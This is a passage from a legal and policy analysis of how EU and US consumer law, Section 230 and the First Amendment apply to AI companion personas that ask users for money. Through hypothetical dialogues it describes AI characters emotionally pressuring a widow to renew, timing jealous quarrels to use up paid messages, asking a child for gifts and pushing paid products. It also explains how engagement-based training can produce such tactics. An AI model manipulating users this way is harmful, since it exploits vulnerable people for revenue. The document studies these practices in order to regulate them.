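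In the EU, item 28 no longer applies, because she is not a child. An authority could still object that the gift screen hides the real-money price. It could also argue undue influence, but one request from a cartoon fox is weak evidence of pressure. Nothing suggests that a 19-year-old who likes him is unusually vulnerable.

In Washington and Oregon she also loses the protections for minors. Washington still requires the operator to tell her, at the start and every three hours, that Pip is not human, which she already knew. The general rules on deception and unfairness still apply, but they did little for Mia's user or for the widow in the true version of Theo's plea.

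A few adults may get some protection by accident. Washington's rules apply to any chatbot directed to minors, whoever is using it, so a 19-year-old with a children's app would benefit. In California, an operator may skip the age check if it treats every user as a child. New York allows the prohibited features only if the operator has checked that the user is not a minor, so an operator that offers them without checking ages breaks the law even if all its users are adults. None of these protections applies to an ordinary adult service with an age check.

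Operators have good reason to exclude minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company that does so in California has to comply only with the age check and a duty to publish how it works. Character.AI began closing open-ended chat to minors in 2025. If other companion apps follow, the clauses on gifts may apply mostly to general assistants and children's products, while the apps with the strongest reasons to solicit gifts serve only adults.

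The rules for minors leave a serious gap, because the best accounts of companions costing young people money come from adults. Chen and Hiniker's participants were all at least 18 during their relationships with AI companions. One woman used up her free messages quarrelling with her AI boyfriend, and the rules would not have protected her even if they had been in force.

There are reasons to treat a 19-year-old differently from a ten-year-old. She can judge prices better, and she may spend her money on a fox. But a rule against telling someone that a relationship depends on a payment would only stop the operator from using that argument, and she could still buy the fox scarves.

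Few legislators have tried to write such a rule. Nearly all the bills in Public Citizen's tracker protect only minors. Virginia's SB 796, which would curb emotional dependence for all users, passed the state senate but will not proceed before 2027. The tracker also describes a 2026 Tennessee law as making it unlawful "to train a chatbot to be manipulative", but that description leaves unclear whether a sales appeal counts. The stated purpose of Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001* (2026) is to protect "consumers and minors" from manipulative or unsafe design. That could support a broader reading, but a statement of purpose does not by itself forbid anything.

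In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed wider protection in published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality. The draft would have forbidden providers to use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users of any age to make unreasonable decisions. That rule did not mention purchases, so it would cover Theo's plea only if a regulator considered buying another year of Premium an unreasonable decision. A separate provision would have let guardians block children's spending. The ban on emotional traps comes closer to the widow's situation than anything in the American state laws, but its vagueness gives officials a lot of discretion.

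The United States has no comparable federal law. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill (text on Bill Sponsor), includes a finding that chatbots can "manipulate emotions" in ways that exploit minors. The bill aims to keep minors away from AI companions, so it would not help a 19-year-old either. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI while President Trump warns the states not to regulate it themselves.

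### Whether the bans are too vague

Critics say that operators cannot tell what these laws forbid. In its testimony, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued that HB 2225 would make compliance "a guessing game". It objected to undefined terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment", which courts would have to interpret by tone, context and intent. It expected cautious companies to restrict harmless conversations or collect more personal data to identify minors. It wanted objective, testable requirements, such as a notice that the chatbot is not human.

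New York's law is more exposed to this criticism. Gluck, who works for the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A children's tutoring chatbot that says "Well done, I'm proud of you" might break the ban on flattery or the one on emotional appeals. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered homework tools, language-learning apps and shopping assistants. Gluck also notes in the comparison of state laws that rules on how a chatbot talks may raise First Amendment problems.

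The objection is much weaker against the clause on gifts. Reason Foundation's testimony does not mention that clause, and the safe harbour it proposed for companies acting in good faith would not have covered violations of it. A company may have to guess whether praise is excessive, but it can identify a request for money, such as Pip asking for a scarf, by searching its logs for messages that mention coins, gifts or Premium. It also knows exactly when a payment screen opened.

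The "reasonable measures" wording also answers part of the objection, since an operator that made an honest effort is not liable for every odd sentence its model produces. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 suggests at least one large company thinks it can accept the wording, though this is limited evidence because ChatGPT does not depend on characters asking for presents.

The words "framed as necessary" are still somewhat vague, and a company's lawyers could argue at length about whether a sad fox has made the friendship conditional. A simpler solution, based on the old rule on host selling, would be to forbid a companion to ask a child for any purchase in the persona's voice, whatever reason it gives. That would be easier to test and would clearly cover Pip. It would also forbid some harmless requests, such as a character in a drawing app suggesting a new set of colours, but the company could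 still show the colours in its shop, under its own name and with a price in real money.

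## Whether a conversation counts as an interface: the Digital Services Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the DSA already protects adults as well as children from platform interfaces that manipulate them or impair their choices. An enforcer can apply it without finding a false statement, a hidden commission or pressure on the customer. Two exclusions leave most companion products outside the article, even though it sounds well suited to personas that ask for money. It is also doubtful whether anything a persona writes is part of an "interface". The DFA proposal would remove the exclusions but keep the word "interface".

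### What Article 25 forbids

Under Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act, providers of online platforms may not "design, organise or operate" their online interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability "to make free and informed decisions". A recital covers practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect", so the provider's intentions don't matter.

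Article 25(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines and names three practices they might cover: giving some choices more prominence than others, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Theo's message to the widow after she turns off renewal is a request to choose again, although the article's example is a pop-up.

The article binds only online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. Micro and small enterprises are exempt if they have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets.

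Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR. If the UCPD covers every practice it applies to, Article 25 never governs a persona's request for money from a consumer, because any such request is a commercial practice. If the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, Article 25 could apply to tactics that the directive allows, such as a curiosity hook that involves no pressure. The first reading is more natural. On that reading, if a consumer group persuades a court that staying in a chat is a transactional decision under the UCPD, it also removes the persona's farewell tactics from the scope of Article 25.

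In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly under Article 25, over the blue checkmarks that X sold to account holders. Users took a checkmark as a sign that X had verified who was behind the account. The exclusion evidently did not stop the Commission. But the people misled were mainly the accounts' readers rather than the buyers of the checkmarks, so the decision offers little guidance on a platform that manipulates its own paying customers.

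### Three companion products

Suppose the operator offers Theo in an app with no other characters. The app stores what the widow writes but shows it to nobody else, so the app is not an online platform and Article 25 doesn't apply.

A service where users publish characters for one another, such as Character.AI, is probably a platform. Its operator could still argue that only the public catalogue of characters counts, and that each private chat is a separate service. A recital to the DSA gives this argument some support, since it applies the rules only to the provider's services that fall within their scope. But people can only use a published character by chatting with it, so separating the chat from the catalogue is artificial.

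A social network that builds a companion into its app is a platform. The network would have only a weak argument that the companion falls outside the DSA's definition of a platform, as private messaging does. The recital on messaging concerns communication between persons, and here one party is the network's own software. A companion on a separate site that shares only a login with the network would be easier to exclude.

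Article 25 could therefore apply to the chat in two of the three products, but it probably does not cover requests for money in either, because it excludes practices covered by the UCPD.

### Whether a persona's sentence is part of the design

The DSA defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps. A persona is software that the operator runs, so an enforcer could argue that the operator "operates" an interface whenever the persona writes. The DSA's recital on dark patterns also mentions steering people through "visual, auditory, or other components". Conversation is the whole interface of a voice-only companion, so a reading that excluded conversation would leave its operator free to manipulate users under the DSA.

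The words on a button already count as part of the interface. Few lawyers would defend the label "No thanks, I don't want to save money" as content rather than interface. It is hard to see why the same sentence should be exempt when an AI character writes it one line above the button. X's checkmark supports the same conclusion, because the problem was what the symbol led people to believe, not where X had placed it.

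An operator would answer that an interface is the means by which people receive content. A social network isn't responsible under Article 25 for every manipulative post it displays, and the DSA has separate rules for illegal content and advertising. The recital refers to the "structure, design or functionalities" of an interface, and the practices named in Article 25(3) all concern how a service presents a choice. This answer is less convincing for a companion, because the operator's own software writes the messages. The operator's better point is that nobody designed the particular sentence, which a language model may produce only once, for one user.

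The most workable reading is that the instructions, training and message triggers an operator designs can be part of the interface, even if the resulting sentence alone is not. Mia's blurred picture fits well, because the message, the picture and the subscription screen that opens on a tap work together as one feature. Theo's plea fits if the software sends it whenever a customer turns off renewal. Leo's quarrel fits only if the operator tuned him to start arguments as the free allowance runs down. On this reading, a jealous remark that the model produced by chance would be content rather than part of the interface.

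American privacy law has a similar problem. California's privacy statute defines a dark pattern as "a user interface designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" undermining a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The dark pattern must therefore itself be an interface, and the definition has no verb such as "operate" to cover what the software does later. Colorado uses nearly the same definition, but its privacy rules also direct companies to avoid emotionally manipulative language when they ask for consent. So wording can matter even under a definition that mentions only interfaces, at least when the user is making a choice. California's SB 1119 avoids the problem by referring to any design choice.

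Some European researchers also wanted to avoid having to decide whether a conversation is an interface. In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a category of "digital commercial practices" that would include all the influences, designs and interactions a consumer meets online. This category would cover a conversation with a persona, because it is plainly an interaction.

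### From a directive to a regulation

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, would repeal the UCPD and re-enact its substance as a regulation. A regulation applies directly, so it would replace 27 national versions of the rules. It would keep the bans on misleading and aggressive practices, the general clause and the existing blacklist. The widow could therefore still make her arguments about undue influence, which don't depend on the meaning of "interface".

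The change also allows central enforcement because, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission wants to pursue "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the present rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, that phrase means harm in at least two thirds of the member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population.

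The maximum fine, 6% of annual revenue, would be small for a company like Character Technologies. At its August 2026 rate, the company's revenue would be about $64 million a year, so the fine would be a little under $4 million, roughly what the company was losing every two weeks.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act covers shops and doorstep sellers as well as apps, which is why Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call its title a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Most of the new duties are in Chapter III, on digital fairness, and a breach of any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice.

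### A general ban and a longer blacklist

Article 10(1) of the proposal would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The verbs come from the DSA, but the ban would bind every trader with an online interface and would not exclude practices that other consumer rules cover. So it would apply to Theo's single-character app. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* says that small companies would have no exemption, because a trader's size would affect only the penalty.

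An authority that failed to establish that a conversation is an interface could still use the re-enacted rules on aggressive practices, but it would have to show pressure. Article 10 does not require pressure, so it could apply to curiosity tactics, which held users longest in the farewell experiments and are hard to call aggressive after the *Compass Banca* ruling. A court would still have to decide when arousing someone's curiosity becomes manipulation.

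A new Part III of Annex I would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten from a leaked draft, which may differ from the published text. Several are familiar from web shops, such as confusing double negatives, preselected extras and repeated scarcity warnings at checkout. Three are closer to what a persona might do:

- presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice;
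- constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made;
- showing misleading notifications which imply that somebody has contacted the user.

None of the ten patterns listed in the draft mentions AI characters or emotional appeals. But Article 10(3) would let the Commission add patterns by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law.

Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the entire blacklist, not just the digital part. They are mainly concerned with unfair conduct offline, but a wider power would also matter for companions. As the proposal stands, the Commission could ban pleas like Theo's by delegated act only if they counted as interface design. If the power covered the whole list, the Commission could describe such pleas simply as a sales practice.

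### What the proposal says about AI

Article 17, on addictive features, comes closest to addressing companion products. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions". Press accounts of the leaked draft were more specific about AI. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reported that the draft covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction. As described there, the provision addresses how much time users spend rather than how much money.

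Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch for such features. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds that reasoning hard to accept, citing the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

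An off switch is an odd remedy for a companion if the feature it turns off is the simulated relationship, because very little of the product would be left. Users who turn off autoplay, by contrast, can still watch videos. The rule would be more useful if it let a user keep Theo's warmth and turn off only his pleas and surprise messages. A persona might also try to talk the user out of using the switch. Article 29 should help, because it would forbid any conduct that undermines compliance with Chapter III, and Sibony and colleagues describe interface design as only one form of such conduct.

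Other rules concern AI agents that buy things. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that Article 26 applies to software that can conclude contracts for its user without human intervention. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking.

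The Commission dealt more directly with companions in a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It describes this duty as covering both features and system behaviour. An operator could argue that the Commission mentions behaviour when it means a chatbot's conversation, so "interfaces" in the DFA proposal must mean something narrower. That argument has some force, though the two proposals have different purposes and the legislature may change the wording of both.

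### The five dialogues under the proposal

| Dialogue | Most relevant new rule | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| The locked photo | Article 10, manipulative interfaces | A reasonable case, since the picture and paywall form one feature |
| The plea to renew | The blacklist, and Article 5(3) on vulnerability | One message is probably too few for the blacklist |
| The paid recommendation | Article 12, advertising based on profiling | A ban, if the operator used health data to target her |
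| The child's gift | Article 14, virtual currencies | A price in euros, and no coins without a parent's approval |
| The costly quarrel | Article 17, addictive features | An off switch, if the quarrels count as such a feature |

Pip's case would change most. Article 14 would require the gift screen to show what the scarf costs in real money. In products directed at minors, or that the trader knows minors use, coins would also be off by default for minors until a parent approves. The operator might say that the girl's father gave his approval by buying the first pack. Once he has switched coins on, Pip's request would still fall under the existing ban on direct exhortations to children. A 19-year-old would also benefit, because buyers of any age would see the price in euros.

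For the widow, the change to the wording on vulnerability matters more than the blacklist. The UCPD's list of infirmity, age and credulity would become "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance", provided the misfortune or circumstance is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The new wording would cover bereavement without the need for a recital.

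Under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, distress or loneliness may change how people respond to commercial pressure. Most lonely people can still judge a price well, so the new wording would not protect them. The new wording covers more causes of vulnerability than the old list but sets a high threshold for the new ones. The widow would need much the same evidence about her state of mind as she does now under the UCPD's misfortune factor.

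Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that the published blacklist includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, so Theo's conduct would fall under it more clearly if he wrote again on each of the next two days. His single message might still count as presenting refusal as the wrong choice, because he describes her decision as something happening "to us".

Article 12 would ban targeted advertising based on profiling if the trader uses sensitive data as the GDPR defines it, which includes health data. If the operator's software recorded that Ada's user had insomnia and chose the drops for that reason, the ban could apply. If it recorded only that her partner had left and recommended a dating service, the ban probably would not apply, although she would be just as vulnerable.

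The Commission's impact assessment preferred a broader ban that would have covered personalised adverts exploiting consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 does not include it, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. The omission matters more for companion products than for most others because people tell companions about misfortunes that are not medical.

Article 26, the rule on paid agents, wouldn't help Ada's user either, because Ada gives her a link and she places the order herself. If Ada could buy the drops for her, the operator would have to disclose the commission and wait for her confirmation. The article would therefore regulate software more strictly for making a purchase than for persuading someone to make one. The proposal's rules on influencers require each message to include the word "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", but they apply to traders who use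 "their popularity among their audience". A persona with millions of followers might qualify, but Ada is speaking to one person who trusts her.

Mia's case depends mostly on Article 10. If her message also appears on the locked phone as "Mia sent you a photo", the blacklist item on fake notifications is a possible alternative, because no photo exists. The operator would say that this item concerns invented human contacts, like those in the NGL case, and that this user knows who Mia is.

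The student's one certain gain would be that Article 3(3) would write into law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, a view that now rests mainly on Commission guidance. She could then complain about the half hour of arguing without proving that it made her buy messages. The off switch would help her less, because she can't turn off Leo's timed jealousy unless the operator tells her it is a feature.

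### Reactions and next steps

EDRi's adviser, Domínguez de Olazábal, welcomes the blacklist because regulators have achieved little when they have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments in each case, but mainly objects that the rest of the proposal leaves users to protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switches to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that the public's frustration became an argument against privacy law. A company could also defend a manipulative feature in a legal dispute by pointing to the switch, so the proposal should say that Article 10 applies whether or not a switch exists.

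Consumer groups had asked for more than the Commission proposed. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published in March, called for a ban on premium virtual currencies, and for real-money prices and a 14-day right to cancel for all in-app purchases. Article 14 requires real-money prices but does not ban the currencies. In *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Goutbeek (2025) had suggested prohibiting AI companions whose advertising-based funding rewards addiction. That would threaten companies like Character.AI, which gets nearly half its revenue from advertising, but would not affect those funded by subscriptions.

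Industry objected to the Digital Fairness Act before it had a text. Goutbeek reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already deals with the harms. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (2026), business associations complained of more layers of regulation in areas EU law already covers extensively. The objection is partly right for companions, since an authority could bring a reasonable case against Theo's operator under existing law. Goutbeek replies that such cases take years because companies can litigate over whether each manipulation was "material". The blacklist would avoid that dispute, but Article 10's general ban would not, because it uses the same idea of material distortion.

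The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) criticises the category of addictive design. Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He adds that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. His criticism of the test is fair for companions, because nobody has established how much time with one is excessive. But requiring a company only to offer an off switch is a fairly small burden, so the Commission needs less evidence for it than for a ban. The objection also does not affect the rules about prices in coins, repeated pressure or manipulative interfaces, because those rules do not depend on anyone being addicted.

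The Parliament and the Council must now each adopt a position and then agree on a text. In draft conclusions of February 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) welcomed the plan for a DFA but stressed that it should avoid "undue new bureaucracy". The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force. If the DFA takes as long as the DSA, about 22 months from proposal to adoption, operators would have to comply from autumn 2029. Legislators could settle the argument about interfaces in the meantime with a short amendment to Article 10 stating that an online interface includes the messages an AI system generates for the trader.

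## Who is answerable for what the persona says, and with what penalties

Suppose an investigator obtains all the records of the company that operates Leo, the jealous persona, and finds that no employee wrote the quarrel that used up the student's free messages and nobody told the model to start one. The operator only trained the model to give replies that keep people writing. The student still paid $2.99, which the operator kept.

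Ordinary training for engagement can lead to such a quarrel. The operator records which of the companion's past replies users answered, or which came shortly before a purchase. It trains a second model to predict those outcomes, then repeatedly adjusts the companion so that its replies score well with the second model. If users tend to answer accusations of disloyalty at once, the companion will make more of them. It could even learn to quarrel when the free allowance is nearly used up, if its input includes something that tracks the allowance, such as the length of that day's chat.

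Researchers at the companion app Chai described a system of this kind in 2023. In tests on new users, rewarding replies for engagement made conversations up to 70% longer. The researchers didn't report whether the characters quarrelled more.

### Intent and knowledge

The operator's likely defence, that it never meant to start arguments, is weak because neither Section 5 nor the UCPD generally requires intent. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against a company whose website let people create and send cheques without verifying that they controlled the accounts. Fraudsters used the site heavily. The company had not joined in the fraud, but the court held it responsible for harm that was a predictable consequence of how it ran the site. The FTC did not have to prove that the company knew about the harm.

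Leo's operator could argue that the quarrel was unpredictable. That argument is weaker now than it was a few years ago, because researchers have since published accounts of companions that quarrel, plead and use up message limits.

The European rule is at least as strict. In the 2015 case about the cable company UPC, an employee gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and the mistake cost him less than €20. The Court of Justice held that it did not matter whether the company had misled him on purpose.

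The company's knowledge still matters. Some rules require it, such as the UCPD's factor on exploiting a misfortune the trader knows about. It also affects whether Leo's quarrel had a hidden commercial purpose. Even if nobody tuned Leo to quarrel, his quarrels start to look like a sales technique if the company keeps the model unchanged after an analyst reports that they increase message sales. In the United States, knowledge also largely determines whether the company pays penalties and whether its executives have to pay personally.

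### Four sources of a sales line

A persona's appeal for money can come from a script, an instruction to the model, a behavior the model learned in training, or a character that another user wrote.

| Source | Example | Who probably answers | The operator's best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | An employee writes Theo's message about forgetting | The operator | The message is lawful |
| Instruction | The operator tells the model to mention Premium when a customer leaves | The operator | The model went beyond the instruction |
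| Learned habit | Leo quarrels because quarrels scored well in training | The operator | Nobody knew, or the law required only reasonable measures |
| Another user's character | A hobbyist publishes a girlfriend who demands gifts as proof of love | Unsettled, but probably the operator for what the model writes | Section 230 |

The argument that the model went beyond its instructions resembles one Air Canada made. In 2022 its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

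*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision, so it binds no other court. It also rests on negligence, because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. But its main point, that the company is responsible for what its chatbot says, is hard to dispute, since a chatbot cannot pay damages or obey a court order. The tribunal also saw no reason for a customer to check one part of a website against another, which supports the view that an accurate help page would not protect Theo's operator.

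Responsibility is less clear when an operator rents its model from another company. If the operator did the training that made Leo quarrelsome, it should answer for the result. If the supplier did, the student can still complain about the operator, which offered her Leo and charged her. A case against the supplier would be harder. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old user, the judge let claims against Google proceed because it had allegedly helped to build the technology. Law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that this reasoning could make any supplier strictly liable for harm from other companies' products. The FTC seems unlikely to go that far over sales messages, given its retreat in the Rytr case.

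The hobbyist who wrote the demanding girlfriend persona is a poor target for legal action, because consumer law mostly binds businesses and the hobbyist earns nothing from the gifts unless the platform shares its revenue with creators.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In the 2022 Match ruling, this protection covered even misleading notices that Match had sent itself, because outside scammers were behind the contacts.

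The operator's own software composes the messages from Mia, Theo and Leo, with no outside scammer behind them. A model learns from other people's writing, but the sentences it sends are new. Under Section 230, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is one of its providers and has no immunity for it. Courts have not settled how this applies to generated text, but it is hard to name anyone except the operator who could have provided Theo's plea.

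The operator has a better argument when the character is the hobbyist's, because the idea of demanding gifts came from someone else. But the software still writes and times each demand, and the operator supplies the coins and the payment screen. These facts are closer to *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016) than to Match. LeadClick ran an advertising network whose members promoted diet products through fake news sites. The appeals court denied it immunity because it knew about the fake sites, took part in the scheme and had the power to control them. By that reasoning, an operator would have trouble blaming the hobbyist if it featured the gift-demanding girlfriend character on its front page because the character sold well.

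Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*. It did not rely on Section 230, although users create most of its characters.

### Whether a plea for money is protected speech

The Supreme Court has treated video games as protected speech since 2011, so dialogue with a fictional companion has a good claim to protection too. Commercial speech receives less protection. This category mainly covers speech that only proposes a sale, but the Court has also included material that mixes selling with other subjects. In those cases it has considered whether the material is an advertisement, whether it refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Theo's message names Premium and the operator gains if the user buys it, but the message doesn't look like an advertisement.

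The operator would argue that the sale and the story are inseparable. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), which involved a company that sold housewares at parties in university dormitories. The parties also covered home economics, but the Court reasoned that the subject could be taught without selling housewares. Theo can likewise express sadness about a parting without mentioning Premium.

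If a companion's plea for money is commercial speech, the First Amendment does not protect a false plea, because it is misleading. To restrict a true one, a government must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is not much broader than necessary.

Two cases about lawyers suggest how a court might apply this test to a grieving widow. In *Ohralik* (1978), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had recruited an injured 18-year-old in her hospital bed, reasoning that a trained persuader can press a vulnerable client in person for an immediate answer. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), it upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days after an accident before writing to victims and their families. The Florida Bar had supported the rule with a two-year study. The widow can put down her phone as she could a letter,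 so her case is probably closer to *Went For It*. A rule that kept personas from mentioning Premium for a week after a customer turns off renewal would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld, but the government would need evidence that such messages do harm.

A jealous character like Leo is much harder to regulate, because a ban on such characters would restrict fiction. A narrower rule could forbid operators to use purchases as a training signal, or to charge for messages during a quarrel. Operators might still object that training is a creative choice, but limits on when they may charge would be easier to defend as ordinary sales regulation.

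### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on speech by AI companions comes from *Garcia*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer, died. He had been talking to a chatbot character based on *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She drew on a concurring opinion by Justice Barrett, who had doubted whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

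The ruling drew strong criticism. Goldman called it plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, whoever the speaker is. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, said the ruling was mistaken. The free speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early decisions about new technologies can become accepted "defaults" for decades.

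The critics are probably right about the word "speech", but this matters less for requests for money than for a wrongful death claim. A court could agree that every sentence Theo writes is speech and still forbid the false threat, just as it could forbid the same threat from a human salesman.

Justice Barrett's doubt also creates a difficulty for Leo's operator. To avoid blame for the quarrel, the operator wants to say that nobody chose the words, but the less anyone chose them, the weaker its claim that they are its own expression. Goldman noticed a similar tradeoff in the defendants' strategy. By stressing users' right to listen, they avoided saying whether they were publishing the content. This kept other defences open but gave up some of their strongest First Amendment arguments.

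Conway's decision on consumer law received less attention. She let Garcia pursue a claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The claim was based on characters that insisted they were real people or posed as therapists, and on the allegation that Sewell had believed they were real. She also let Garcia pursue an unjust enrichment claim, which alleged that the company had received monthly subscription fees and large amounts of her son's data. The company answered that he had received premium features in return, but Conway would not yet rule that these were adequate.

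Both decisions concern what a plaintiff may try to prove, because a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true. Goldman objected that the characters' claims were editorial content or gameplay rather than marketing. That objection has some force when a character says she is a real queen, but much less when one asks a customer to keep paying for Premium.

No appeals court reviewed any of this. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but are not bound by it.

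### Challenges to newer laws

No company seems to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court so far. The nearest disputes concern social media and image generators:

- The trade association NetChoice (2026) is suing to block Minnesota's requirement that social media sites carry warning labels, as compelled speech. A federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law in 2025, and the state has appealed.
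- Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in November 2026 over a law against "psychologically exploitative" features for children under 16. Smalley (2026), in *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*, reports that they rely on free speech and Section 230.
- xAI failed in September 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools. The judge found that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

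The label cases are a greater threat to some companion laws' notice requirements than to others. Courts are more tolerant of compelled disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to software" and "The maker of these drops pays us" fit that description better than a warning about mental health does.

Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the judge in the xAI case for holding a delay of almost three months against the company. Washington's governor signed HB 2225 in March 2026, so an operator that asked a court this month to block the law before it takes effect on 1 January might face the same objection. The operator could still challenge the law after that date.

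### What the FTC can collect

Even if the FTC proves that Theo's threat was false, it may not be able to get the widow her money back. For decades the agency sued in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and judges ordered refunds even though the section mentions only injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday loan case in which a lower court had ordered the defendants to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not allow such orders.

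The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19. If the company broke a specific FTC rule, or a statute that Congress treats like one, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case, then sue and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The false threat might meet that standard, but the true plea and an unplanned quarrel almost certainly would not.

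The FTC cannot get civil penalties for most first violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act. A company risks them if it violates an existing FTC order against it, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in a litigated order against someone else. No FTC rule covers a persona's emotional appeals, so the first operator to lose a case over them might only have to stop using them.

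Two settlements from the same week in October 2026 illustrate the difference a rule can make. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes car dealers accused under the FTC Act of advertising prices that left out mandatory charges. The dealers agreed to change their conduct, and the newsletter mentions no payment. A martial arts franchisor and its sales firm, accused under both the FTC Act and the Franchise Rule, agreed to pay $1.85 million. Settlements depend on many things, but the Franchise Rule gave the FTC a direct way to seek money.

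ROSCA can do the same for subscriptions, because Congress treats a violation of it as a violation of an FTC rule. It allows refunds and, for knowing violations, penalties of up to $53,088 each at the 2025 rate. If an operator had renewed 5,000 subscriptions without informed consent, the maximum would be about $265 million, though a judge would set a far lower penalty based on the company's culpability and ability to pay. Of the five dialogues, this helps only with the false version of Theo's plea.

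The FTC also brings claims under several laws in one case. On 2 October 2026, the FTC and the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer. The Wiley newsletter lists claims under the FTC Act, ROSCA, state consumer laws and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which among other things forbids using false statements to obtain people's financial details. The plaintiffs are seeking money and an injunction. An operator whose persona lied to get a user's card number could face a similar combination of claims.

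### State law and private suits

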